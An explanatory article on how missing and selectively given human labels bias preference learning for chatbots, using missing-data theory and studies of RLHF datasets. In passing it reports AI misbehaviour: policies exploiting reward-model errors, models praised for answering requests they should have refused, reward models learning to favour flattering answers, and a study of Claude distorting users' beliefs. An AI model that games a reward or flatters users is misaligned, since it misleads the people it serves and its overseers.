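# Learning human preferences when only some model outputs are labelled

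## Preference learning and the three kinds of missing label

Preference learning trains an AI system on human judgements of its outputs. Developers use it mainly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because people can recognise a helpful or tactful answer much more easily than they can write down what makes it so. But people judge only a small fraction of a chatbot's answers, and those answers are seldom a random sample. Statisticians call this problem missing data, and they know it from surveys that some people decline to answer and medical trials that some patients leave early. Much of their theory applies to preference learning, with the same limits.

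A person writes a prompt, the model responds, and somebody judges the response. The judgement may be a rating of one response, such as a thumbs-up, or a choice between two responses to the same prompt. Here, a label means a recorded judgement of either kind. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds a reminder to check a recent source, and the person prefers the second. Liu and colleagues note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, which helps to explain why pairwise choices became so common.

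### From choices to a trained model

Most methods turn choices into numbers through the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a a score r(a), and assumes that the chance of a person preferring a to b depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of one point gives the better response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of three points gives it a 95% chance. Adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities, so no number of pairwise choices can determine the absolute level of the scores. The formula is also an approximation. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) points out that preferences can run in a circle (a over b, b over c, c over a),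 which no single set of scores can reproduce.

Once the developer has a model that can follow instructions, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the labels in two steps. The first step fits a reward model, usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. For each labelled pair, with chosen response w and rejected response l, training reduces the loss −log σ(r(w) − r(l)). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows that this is maximum likelihood estimation under the Bradley–Terry model, which means the fitted scores are those that make the recorded choices most probable. If the reward model scores the chosen response two points higher, the loss is about 0.13; if it scores it two points lower, the loss is about 2.13. In the second step, the language model, treated as a policy that assigns each response a probability,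 generates new responses and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then shifts probability towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from the starting policy. Without the penalty, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. People label only the pairs used in the first step, so the second step relies entirely on scores extrapolated from those labels.

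Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. Write π₀ for the starting policy and β for the strength of the penalty. The policy that does best under a given reward then has the form π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Turned round, the equation gives the score in terms of the policy: r(a) = β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + β log Z. The awkward constant Z is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels from the difference r(w) − r(l), and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only that difference. DPO can therefore train the policy directly on the loss

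−log σ( β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ).

Both methods average the loss over the labelled pairs, so a pair that nobody compared adds no term, whichever output a person would have preferred.

### What the developer wants and what the log holds

Let X be the prompt and its response or pair of responses, plus whatever else the log records about the occasion. Let Y be the judgement a person would give, with Y = 1 for approval (or for choosing the first response of a pair) and Y = 0 otherwise. We assume Y exists even when nobody records it. Let S = 1 if the log contains the judgement and S = 0 if it does not, and let e be the labelling probability, the chance that S = 1.

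The developer wants to know the share of all outputs that people would approve of, P(Y = 1), or the chance that they would approve of an output of a particular kind, P(Y = 1 | X). The log contains X and S for every output but Y only where S = 1. The developer can use it to learn P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1), the chance of approval among outputs of that kind *that received a label*, which may differ from P(Y = 1 | X).

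Suppose, as a running example, that a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are satisfactory and 300 are not. Users rate 2% of the satisfactory answers and 10% of the unsatisfactory ones, and every rating is honest. The log then contains 14 thumbs-up, 30 thumbs-down and 956 unrated answers. Of the unrated answers, 686 are satisfactory and 270 are not, but the log doesn't show which are which. An analyst who divides the thumbs-up by all the ratings gets 14/44, an approval rate of 32%, when the true rate is 70%.

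The invented users rate 4.4% of their answers, but real users can rate a smaller share. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 software developers who used a coding assistant, Cider Chat, for nine weeks. They had about 6,300 conversations with it, totalling about 36,000 turns. Every response had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but the developers pressed one on only about 200 turns (0.6%), spread over 2% of the conversations.

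### Three kinds of missingness

A low labelling rate does not by itself bias an average; 44 ratings chosen at random would give a noisy but unbiased estimate of the approval rate. Bias comes from how e varies. The usual classification of the ways it can vary grew out of *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), which set out the conditions under which an analyst can ignore the process that caused the data to be missing.

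Labels are **missing completely at random** (MCAR) when the labelling probability depends on neither the output nor the judgement: P(S = 1 | X, Y) = P(S = 1). A chatbot company could achieve this by selecting one answer in fifty at random and paying raters who must judge every answer they receive. The labelled answers are then a random sample of all the answers, so even their unadjusted approval rate matches the overall rate, apart from sampling noise.

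Labels are **missing at random** (MAR) when the probability of labelling may depend on recorded information but, given that information, does not depend on the judgement: P(S = 1 | X, Y) = P(S = 1 | X). Despite the name, the labelling can be very uneven. Suppose a company has 500 answers about coding and 500 about travel, and sends raters a random 20% of the coding answers and a random 2% of the travel answers. People would approve of 90% of the coding answers and 50% of the travel answers. The raters approve of 90 coding answers out of 100 and 5 travel answers out of 10, so the crude approval rate is 95/110, or 86%. Within each topic, the ratings are a fair sample. Because the log records the topic, the company can weight each topic's rate by its share of all 1,000 answers and get the correct rate, 70%.

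Labels are **missing not at random** (MNAR) when the probability of labelling still depends on the judgement after we account for all the recorded information. We assume that the 1,000-answer log records nothing that would explain why users rate bad answers five times as often as good ones, so its missing labels are MNAR. It is plausible that users rate bad answers more often. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a study of feedback that users give in ordinary chat, classed only 1.25% of user messages as positive feedback and attributes this to people often ending the conversation once they are satisfied. The percentage alone cannot establish that explanation, since positive messages would also be rare if few users were satisfied.

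Whether labels are MAR or MNAR depends on what the log records as well as on how users behave. For example, dissatisfied users might tend to rephrase their question, and users might rate an answer more often after rephrasing, whatever they think of the answer. The labels may then be missing at random if the log includes the rephrasing, but they are missing not at random if it doesn't.

Authors differ in how they use these terms. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) traces the differences back to Rubin's original paper, which never mentions MCAR, though it has a related condition that the observed data are "observed at random". Rubin's definition of MAR concerns only the pattern of missing values that actually occurred, while most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. The equations above express this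 stronger definition. Seaman and colleagues describe an exchange of letters in which two statisticians disagreed over a dataset that had no missing values, even though the chance of values being missing depended on the values themselves. The data were MAR by Rubin's definition but not by the stronger one. Some authors also apply "MCAR" to labelling that depends on recorded covariates but not on outcomes, which is MAR in the sense used here.

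### Ignorability

The distinction determines whether an analyst can leave the labelling process out of the calculation. A labelled output in the log has probability P(Y | X) · P(S = 1 | X, Y), the chance of that judgement times the chance that someone records it. The probability of an unlabelled output is the sum of the probabilities of approval and disapproval, each multiplied by its chance of going unrecorded. Under MAR, both judgements have the same chance of going unrecorded, 1 − e(X). Since the probabilities of approval and disapproval sum to one, an unlabelled output contributes only 1 − e(X), which does not depend on Y. Fitting a model of Y to the labelled outputs alone therefore gives exactly the same answer as fitting it to the whole log.

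Statisticians call the missingness *ignorable* in such a case. Rubin proved the general result for likelihood and Bayesian methods, provided that the parameters governing the labelling are distinct from those governing the judgements, so that knowing one set places no restriction on the other. For inferences based on how an estimate would vary over repeated samples, he also required the observed data to be observed at random.

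This result applies to the reward model in RLHF, which is fitted to labelled pairs by maximum likelihood. Under MAR, developers may ignore the unlabelled pairs when fitting it. But ignorability covers only the model of Y given X, not crude averages, as the coding and travel answers showed. It also requires that the model can represent the true judgement probabilities. Where the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong, the fitted scores are a compromise among the labelled pairs, so labelling a different selection of pairs would change the scores even with labels missing at random. Seaman and colleagues warn more generally that practitioners may take "ignorability" to mean that they can ignore the fact that data are missing.

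Under MNAR the cancellation fails. A missing label is then some evidence about the judgement, but what we can infer from it depends on how labelling varies with Y, which we cannot determine from the log.

### Identification and overlap

A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of the kind observed, together with stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. With 44 ratings, the analyst is unsure of the approval rate partly because the sample is small. More logging would fix that, but it would not remove any bias from the missing ratings. A log a thousand times as long, from the same users, would contain about 14,000 thumbs-up and 30,000 thumbs-down, so the crude rate would still be 32%, with a very narrow margin of error. Frauen and colleagues make the same point about AI judges, which are language models that stand in for human raters. If a judge systematically favours long answers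 and no unbiased human labels exist, more judged examples only make the biased estimate more precise. Frauen and colleagues also list selectively observed outcomes among the reasons identification is hard for language models, and ask developers to state their assumptions openly.

MAR is one such assumption. It equates P(Y = 1 | X) with P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1), which can be estimated from the log, and averaging that quantity over all outputs gives the overall approval rate. A second assumption is needed because P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1) is undefined for a kind of output that never receives a label. This assumption, called *overlap* or *positivity*, is that e(X) is greater than zero for every kind of output of interest. If the company had sent raters no travel answers, its labels would still have been missing at random, because whether an answer got a label would have depended only on its topic. But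 the log would not have shown whether people liked the travel answers. Many theorems require *strict* overlap, in which e(X) stays above some fixed positive number. Without this stronger condition, the labelling probability can be so small that only one or two ratings are available for thousands of answers.

Overlap is easier to check than MAR. The log shows the labelling rate for each kind of output, so gaps in overlap are usually visible, at least when the kinds are few and well defined. MCAR can also be partly checked, since it is false if users rate coding answers more often than travel answers. MAR can't be checked from the log, because all the hypothetical chatbots below would produce, on average, the same 14 thumbs-up, 30 thumbs-down and 956 silences.

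| Satisfactory answers out of 1,000 | Share of satisfactory answers rated | Share of unsatisfactory answers rated | Kind of missingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 3.3% | MNAR |
| 318 | 4.4% | 4.4% | MCAR |
| 700 | 2% | 10% | MNAR |
| 900 | 1.6% | 30% | MNAR |

Even an infinite log shows only how often each kind of output occurs, how often it receives a label, and how often users approve the labelled ones. It does not constrain P(Y = 1 | X, S = 0), the chance of approval among unlabelled outputs of that kind. If this probability equals the approval rate among labelled outputs of the same kind, the labels are missing at random (MAR). Any other value makes them missing not at random (MNAR) without changing the log. Every MNAR explanation therefore has a MAR counterpart that fits the data equally well, so a good fit to the labelled data cannot help an analyst choose between them. That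 choice requires outside information, such as a follow-up survey of silent users or a defensible assumption about what drives people to rate.

### The selective labels problem

Machine-learning researchers studied this structure in courts and banks before they studied it in chatbots. Lakkaraju and colleagues named it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), with bail as the main example. We learn whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge releases him before trial, so anyone testing a predictive algorithm against past cases has outcomes only for released defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues studied the same problem in 2018. It also occurs in lending, since a bank sees repayment only from the applicants it accepts. In the notation used here, X is the applicant's file, Y is repayment and S = 1 marks an accepted application. D'Amour (2025) argues in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems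 when humans make the decisions* that the core of the problem is that the data come from the decision system one hopes to improve.

Bail and automated lending can fail in different ways. A judge may react to something that no file records, such as a defendant's manner in the courtroom. If that is also related to whether the defendant will return, the outcomes are missing not at random. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers only partial identification, meaning a range of values compatible with the data, when the decision-maker may see more than the record shows. It obtains a single value under the two assumptions described above, MAR given the recorded information and strict overlap.

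Unlike a judge, an automated lender uses only recorded information. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a decision-maker that computes a score from X and accepts everyone at or above a threshold. X alone determines S, so the labels are missing at random by construction. But no one below the threshold has a label, so overlap fails for the applicants about whom the bank knows least. This helps explain why standard corrections for sample selection often fail on selective labels even when the record omits nothing relevant, as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. They propose using the consistency of expert decisions to supply some of the information that the outcomes lack.

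Both patterns occur in chatbot labels. The users in the running example are like the judge, because their decision to rate depends on something missing from the log. A safety filter that withholds some answers from users is like the lender's threshold, because it leaves a region of outputs with no ratings.

Unlike a bank, which has only the applicants who come to it, a developer can have a language model generate another million answers to any set of prompts at little cost. The developer can therefore learn the distribution of X almost as precisely as it likes, for any policy it is considering, including one that no user has yet tried. A bank must estimate that distribution from its files. But the generated answers are all unlabelled (S = 0), so although they show in detail which kinds of output the labels fail to cover, they leave P(Y = 1 | X, S = 0) as undetermined as before.

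## How labels go missing in practice

Several people and rules affect whether a model's output gets a label before a developer trains on it. The log often shows only that the label is missing. To tell whether labels are MCAR, MAR or MNAR, an analyst needs to know who made the decision and what they were reacting to. The table lists the stages from an output's generation to its inclusion in the training set.

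| What happens | Who decides | What the decision depends on | What the log records | Plausible reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model never produces the response | The developer, by choosing the model and the number of samples | The probability the policy gives the response | No entry for the response, though the developer can compute its probability | MAR, often without overlap |
| The whole conversation is absent | The user, by refusing to share it, or the developer, by deleting it | Privacy, trust, storage rules | Often nothing | Uncertain; MNAR if refusal goes with dissatisfaction |
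| Nobody sends the output to annotators | The developer or a labelling company | A random draw, a topic quota, or a member of staff's impression | The rule, if somebody saved it | MCAR, MAR or MNAR respectively |
| The annotator skips it or calls a tie | The annotator | Length, expertise, fatigue, how close the two responses are | A skip or tie, if the interface offers one | MNAR when the closeness of the pair is the reason |
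| The user gives no rating | The user | Satisfaction, effort, ability to check the answer | Silence | MNAR |
| The developer discards the label | The developer | Agreement among raters, or a rater's apparent carelessness | Every vote internally, often only the survivors in public | MNAR for anyone who sees only the survivors |

### Outputs that no rater sees

A developer samples only a few of the responses a policy could give. If a response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the developer draws four responses to the prompt, the chance of seeing it is about 4 in 10,000. For a given prompt and policy, the draw cannot depend on what a person would have thought of the response, so these labels are missing at random. The difficulty is a lack of overlap, because raters might love a style of answer that the current model almost never produces, and labelling more of its usual answers would not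 reveal that.

Whole conversations can also be missing. BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in August 2022, is one of the few deployments with detailed public data. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,000 of its conversations, all from adults who had agreed to share them. The data therefore leaves out everyone who declined, including both their ratings and the messages they left unrated. If they declined because they disliked the chatbot, the remaining ratings are too favourable, and researchers could not detect this from the data.

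Deletion can have a similar effect. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations with its chatbot, Claude, for a limited period and rated ones for longer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) therefore used more than 500,000 rated interactions to study how often Claude risked distorting users' beliefs or taking over their decisions, and how this changed over a year. The same deletion would remove the 956 unrated answers from the log in the running example, leaving only the 14 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. Nobody could then estimate the labelling probability, because the number of unrated answers would be unknown.

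The rate of risky interactions rose over the year, but the researchers warn that a change in who rates could explain part of the rise. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer to complain about. Suppose users submit 100 ratings about mistakes and 10 about emotionally fraught conversations, and the ratings about mistakes later fall to 40. The share of ratings about fraught conversations would then rise from 9% to 20%, although their number has not changed.

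### Choosing what to send to annotators

Paid annotators judge what a developer or a labelling company sends them. The missing labels are MCAR if the items are drawn at random, and MAR if they are chosen by a recorded topic quota. If staff instead read through conversations and forward the ones that look worrying, the missing labels are MNAR, because the staff's impression probably resembles the verdict an annotator would reach and is rarely logged. If staff recorded a one-line reason for each choice, the missing labels would be closer to MAR.

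Public datasets seldom include such notes. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), an outside analyst can usually see the prompt, the candidate responses and the label, often a timestamp, and sometimes an identifier for the rater. Detailed logs of which tasks went to which raters are often missing, and there is usually no record of a rater's workload, breaks, time on task or earlier exposure to disturbing material.

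Suppose a labelling company sends medical prompts to one team and travel prompts to another, and the medical team is stricter. An analyst without the routing log cannot tell whether low medical ratings come from strict raters or bad answers. If the company also lets the medical team skip more items, the labels may be missing at random in the company's records, which identify the team, but missing not at random in the public version, which omits it.

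Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on the judgements themselves. They hypothesise that raters under sustained strain come to prefer different responses, such as ones that offer immediate emotional validation. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters under such strain, and the strain raises their chance of preferring a certain kind of response by δ, the overall preference rate for that kind of response rises by fδ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, a response that would have won half its comparisons wins 53%, however many labels the developer collects. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that adds about 0.12 to the difference in scores.

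Nobody has yet shown that this happens. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation, and the numbers above are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that would check whether raters' judgements drift within a working session, and whether many raters' judgements shift at once when the rules or the material change. The audit needs rater identifiers and timestamps, and some of its tests need exposure records that only the companies hold.

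### Skips and ties

An annotator may skip a pair, and whether the missing label is MAR depends on the reason. If annotators skip long responses because reading them takes time, the missing labels are MAR, since the log records length. If they skip pairs because they find the two responses equally good, the label is missing because of the judgement itself. Asking annotators for a reason when they skip would separate the two cases.

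Labels can go missing after they are collected. The basic Bradley–Terry loss has no term for a tie, so a developer may drop pairs that labellers judged equal, which can distort the fitted scores.

Some interfaces offer neither a skip nor a tie, so every pair gets a label, even when the annotator has no view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the distribution of answers dramatically. A complete set of labels may therefore mean only that annotators had no way to decline.

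### How many answers users rate

There appears to be no published figure for the share of answers that users rate on the largest consumer chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The best available figures come from smaller or older systems. BlenderBot 3 users pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on roughly 4% of the chatbot's messages. In the coding assistant described earlier, developers rated 0.6% of turns. *Reading Between the Lines* attributes this low rate to their reluctance to interrupt their work.

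The measured feedback rate depends heavily on whether one counts conversations or users. The same BlenderBot ratings cover 19% of conversations and come from 31% of users. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset in which 38,992 of about 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, just under 4%, contained feedback. That figure counts remarks that users typed, such as "wrong", and doesn't measure how often they pressed a button.

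Users rate outputs much more often when asked. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial of an AI agent for analysing genetic data, in which researchers asked participants for feedback and received 96 forms for 111 conversations. This is not an exact response rate, because one analysis could span several conversations, but it is far above 4%.

The design of the interface also affects how much feedback users give and how good it is. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users of chatbots and identified four barriers to good feedback, which they call common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. They then built an interface to lower these barriers and tested it with 20 people, who gave more frequent and better feedback than they did with ordinary ChatGPT. Verifiability is the most troubling barrier for missing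 data, because if users stay silent when they cannot check an answer, labels will be scarce on the hard questions where a developer most needs them.

### Which answers users rate

The BlenderBot study allows a rare check on which messages go unrated, because crowdworkers also judged a sample of messages that users had not rated. By majority vote of three crowdworkers per message, 82.5% of the unrated messages were good, compared with 89.7% of the messages users had liked and between 38% and 71% of those they had disliked, depending on the reason the user gave. Combined with the message counts that Xu and colleagues report, these percentages imply that users rated about 3.3% of the good messages and 6.8% of the bad ones. Users were therefore about twice as likely to rate a bad message as a good one, whereas the running example assumes they are five times as likely.

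The same counts show how much of the error comes from missing labels. Users gave a thumbs-up in 48% of their ratings, while the crowdworkers' verdicts imply that 82% of all messages were good. If users had rated the same messages but agreed with the crowdworkers, 68% of the ratings would have been positive. Correcting for selection would therefore remove only about 14 points of the 34-point gap. The other 20 come from disagreement between users and crowdworkers.

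This does not quite prove that the labels are MNAR. The crowdworkers reached their verdicts by reading the conversation, so a good enough model of the text might predict them. If users' decisions to rate depended only on the text, the labels would be MAR. They are MNAR if a user's private satisfaction also affects that decision. This seems likely, since users know what they wanted and crowdworkers have to guess, but the crowdworkers' verdicts cannot establish it.

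Dissatisfied people do not always rate more often than satisfied ones. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, studied 8,880 customer-support contacts at a consumer-goods firm, some with an automated assistant and some with people on the telephone. Customers rated 537 of them, about 6%. Their ratings averaged 3.62 out of 5, while a language model's satisfaction scores for all the contacts, based on the transcripts, averaged 2.91. The comparison is imperfect because the model's scores correlated at about 0.65 with customers' own, the model may score more harshly than customers do, and the study comes from a company whose product does this kind of scoring. But it is plausible that dissatisfied customers rated less often here. Many of the ratings came at the end of a conversation, which a customer who gives up in anger may never reach, whereas a button beside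 every message lets people rate when they are annoyed.

The direction of the bias therefore has to be measured for each system. The bias can be large. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployment with a measured quality of 34% and an estimated true quality of 83%.

### Feedback inside the conversation

Users who never press a rating button may still give feedback in their messages. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations as feedback or not. The conversations came from two public collections. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare chatbots, and WildChat comes from people who received free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. Praise was rare, and negative feedback included complaints, corrections, requests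 for clarification and attempts to rephrase the question. On this broad definition, well over half of the later messages contained feedback. It appeared in 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS and 30 of 34 in WildChat, and in nearly all messages from the fifth onwards.

These rates cover only conversations with at least two user messages, so they leave out anyone who read one answer and left, whether satisfied or not. The LMSYS conversations also came from an earlier study that had already found feedback in them. The results show that people who keep talking to a chatbot often react to its previous answer, but not how often users in general react.

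Labels can go missing again when a developer searches the log for these remarks to train on. Liu, Zhang and Choi asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to identify the feedback in the fully annotated conversations. With their best prompt, it found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A training set built this way would omit the judgements the model missed, even though they are in the log.

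They also compared the prompts behind praised answers with random prompts, using about 1,000 from each group in each collection. In the introduction, they describe the praised prompts as slightly lower in quality and more toxic. The detailed results show higher toxicity in both collections but lower quality only in LMSYS. In WildChat, the praised prompts had the highest average quality of any group. When they read through examples, they found users praising a model for answering requests it should have refused, and in LMSYS sometimes praising it to coax it into further harmful answers.

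Developers can see the prompt, so they can adjust for an excess of praise on toxic prompts. Strategic praise is harder to adjust for, because the label is not an honest judgement of the answer. Either problem might help explain why learning from the feedback gave mixed results. When the researchers trained a small model, Vicuna-7B, to imitate praised answers in LMSYS and avoid criticised ones, its score on a benchmark of difficult user requests fell from 26.0 to 21.3. A second model, Mistral-7B, improved in most of the tests.

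### Labels that the developer throws away

Developers also discard labels they already have. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, they commonly filter out or give less weight to items on which raters disagree. Suppose three people judge each answer and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts. An answer that 60% of people approve of gets three approvals with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and three disapprovals with probability 0.4³ = 0.064. It is therefore kept 28% of the time, and 77% of those unanimous verdicts are approvals. An answer that 90% of people approve of is kept 73% of the time. The filter removes more of the contested answers and makes those that remain look less contested than they are. The developer can easily avoid this by keeping all the votes, but anyone who receives only the filtered data cannot undo the filter.

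Developers may also drop labels from people who seem careless. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two responses and asks which is better, and users have no obligation to choose thoughtfully. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. Let μ be the share of comparisons in which people who pay attention prefer the stronger model, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who picks at random to 1 for someone who always judges properly. The user then picks the stronger model with probability

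1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

If μ is 0.9, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model in about 45 of 50 comparisons and a careless one in about 25. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from these counts, and the developer drops the users who score lowest. The developer must know μ from another source, because it can't be worked out from the choices alone. If everyone picks the stronger model 60% of the time, μ could be 0.6 with everyone fully attentive, or 1 with everyone at an attentiveness of 0.2.

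Cai and Li simulated 400 users, each making 50 comparisons. A reward model made the attentive judgements, and the rest were random. They trained a model by DPO on all the labels, and then on only those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the model it started from, from 63% to 67% in one setting and from 67% to 73% in another. When both responses came from the same model, filtering made no difference to the win rate, because careless users no longer stood out.

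In the simulation, everyone who paid attention had the same taste. Real users differ. Someone who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's shorter answers half the time would choose the stronger model in about 25 of 50 comparisons, like someone choosing at random. The filter would discard that person's labels because of the preferences they express, so the labels would be missing not at random, and minority tastes would be lost first. Cai and Li suggest letting attentiveness and μ vary with the topic, which would help if tastes differed by topic, but not if they differed between people asking the same things.

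### Whether there is a judgement to miss

All of this assumes that a judgement Y exists for every output, whether or not anyone records it. Ghafouri and colleagues dispute that assumption. They draw on a 1964 finding by the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared people's answers to the same survey questions at different times and found them only weakly related on several issues. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion and were answering anyway, and such answers became known as *non-attitudes*. If raters do the same with chatbot responses, then for some missing labels there is no judgement Y to recover.

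Their evidence comes from people who rated the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, they found 44 cases in which a person gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes. For example, one person scored a "Hello" and the chatbot's greeting at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. In one of these, a person gave two different scores to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that a reader could find balanced or evasive.

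PluriHarms asked people to rate how harmful prompts were, and compared their scores for prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a rewording of it. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

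The examples are convincing, but they do not show how common non-attitudes are. The 25 cases come from a group that the researchers selected for large discrepancies, and the PluriHarms comparisons involve only seven pairs of prompts. The effect of removing inconsistent raters is also hard to interpret. Consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

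Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and are mainly concerned with value-laden or ambiguous questions. They also consider the alternative interpretation that a person who chooses A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A. They accept this for constructed preferences, but argue that this interpretation cannot distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a choice that depends on the order of the responses.

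The missing-data framework can be kept under the rival reading if Y is defined as the answer a person would give to a question with specified wording and options, rather than as a settled fact in the person's mind. P(Y = 1 | X) is then a probability over people and occasions. The definitions of MCAR, MAR and MNAR still apply, but the quantity to be estimated now depends on how the question is asked.

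Suppose 1,000 people see two greetings, and only 200 have a preference, 150 of them for the first. If people without a preference may decline to choose, the first greeting wins 75% of the recorded choices. If everyone must choose and the other 800 split evenly, it wins 550 out of 1,000, or 55%. An analyst who treats the 800 missing labels as hidden choices, and estimates them perfectly, will correct 75% to 55%. That is right if the developer wants to predict forced choices, but not if the developer wants to know what share of people with a preference prefer the first greeting.

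## What goes wrong when missing labels are ignored

The simplest way to handle unlabelled outputs is to leave them out and learn from the rest. For a yes/no judgement, the resulting error has an exact formula. Let e₁ be the chance that an output receives a label if a person would approve of it, and e₀ the chance if a person would disapprove. Among outputs of kind X, the share that people both approve of and label is P(Y = 1 | X) · e₁, and the share that they disapprove of and label is P(Y = 0 | X) · e₀. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds of approval among labelled outputs:

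labelled odds = true odds × e₁/e₀

labelled log-odds = true log-odds + log(e₁/e₀)

In the running example the labelled odds are 7/3 × 0.02/0.10 = 0.467, which gives the approval rate of 32% found earlier.

The approval rate among labelled answers depends on the ratio of e₁ to e₀, not on how large they are. If users rated 20% of the satisfactory answers and every unsatisfactory one, the log would hold ten times as many labels, but the approval rate would still be 32%. The same ratio distorts the approval rate most in the middle of the scale. A ratio of one fifth lowers a true rate of 99% to 95%, but a true rate of 50% to 17%. Missing labels can also reverse a comparison between chatbots. Suppose a second chatbot satisfies its users 80% of the time, and they rate 20% of its bad answers but still rate 2% of its good ones. Its labelled odds are 4 × 0.02/0.20 = 0.4, an approval rate of 29%, so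 it appears worse than the first chatbot even though it satisfies its users more often.

More labels of the same kind would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong rate, and a reward model trained on them has the same problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that neural networks often learn well despite random label errors, which tend to cancel out, but that standard training does not remove errors that lean in one direction.

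### When the shift affects training

Epidemiologists create this kind of bias on purpose. To study a rare disease, they may examine every patient who has it and only a few people who do not, then correct for the imbalance. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, derive the log-odds formula for such samples and note that it still holds when the ratio e₁/e₀ varies with X. If the ratio is constant, a logistic model fitted to the selected sample has the right slopes and only its intercept is wrong, a result that *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, traces to a 1979 paper by Prentice and Pyke. Epidemiologists chose the ratio, so they can correct the intercept by subtracting the ratio's logarithm, but a developer with a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cannot do this without knowing the ratio.

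A developer can sometimes ignore missing labels and still train the right policy. Suppose a reward model's score is the log-odds of a thumbs-up, and users are five times as likely to rate an answer they dislike as one they like. If this ratio is the same for every answer, every score is too low by log 5, or about 1.6 points. This uniform shift does not change the best policy, because the normalising constant Z absorbs it. However, the developer's estimate of the approval rate would be badly wrong.

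Training goes wrong when the ratio between the rates at which good and bad answers get rated differs between kinds of answer. For example, a chatbot might give both blunt and flattering answers, and people would approve of 70% of each. Users rate 2% of the good answers of either kind. They rate 10% of the bad blunt answers but only 4% of the bad flattering ones, because a pleasant tone makes them less inclined to complain. Among the rated answers, approval is 32% for blunt answers and 54% for flattering ones. The reward model therefore learns to score flattering answers log 2.5, or 0.92 points, higher, although users like the two kinds equally.

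A developer who knows the ratio can correct the scores only if the model can represent the truth. In an invented example from Fithian and Hastie, oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease for the 10% of people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else, but the analyst's model allows only a single effect. When the model is fitted to the whole population, oatmeal appears to multiply the odds of disease by about 4. When it is fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people, with the usual correction, the estimate is 0.44. The selection changes how much each group influences the fit, and adjusting the intercept cannot undo that.

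### When labelling depends on the pair

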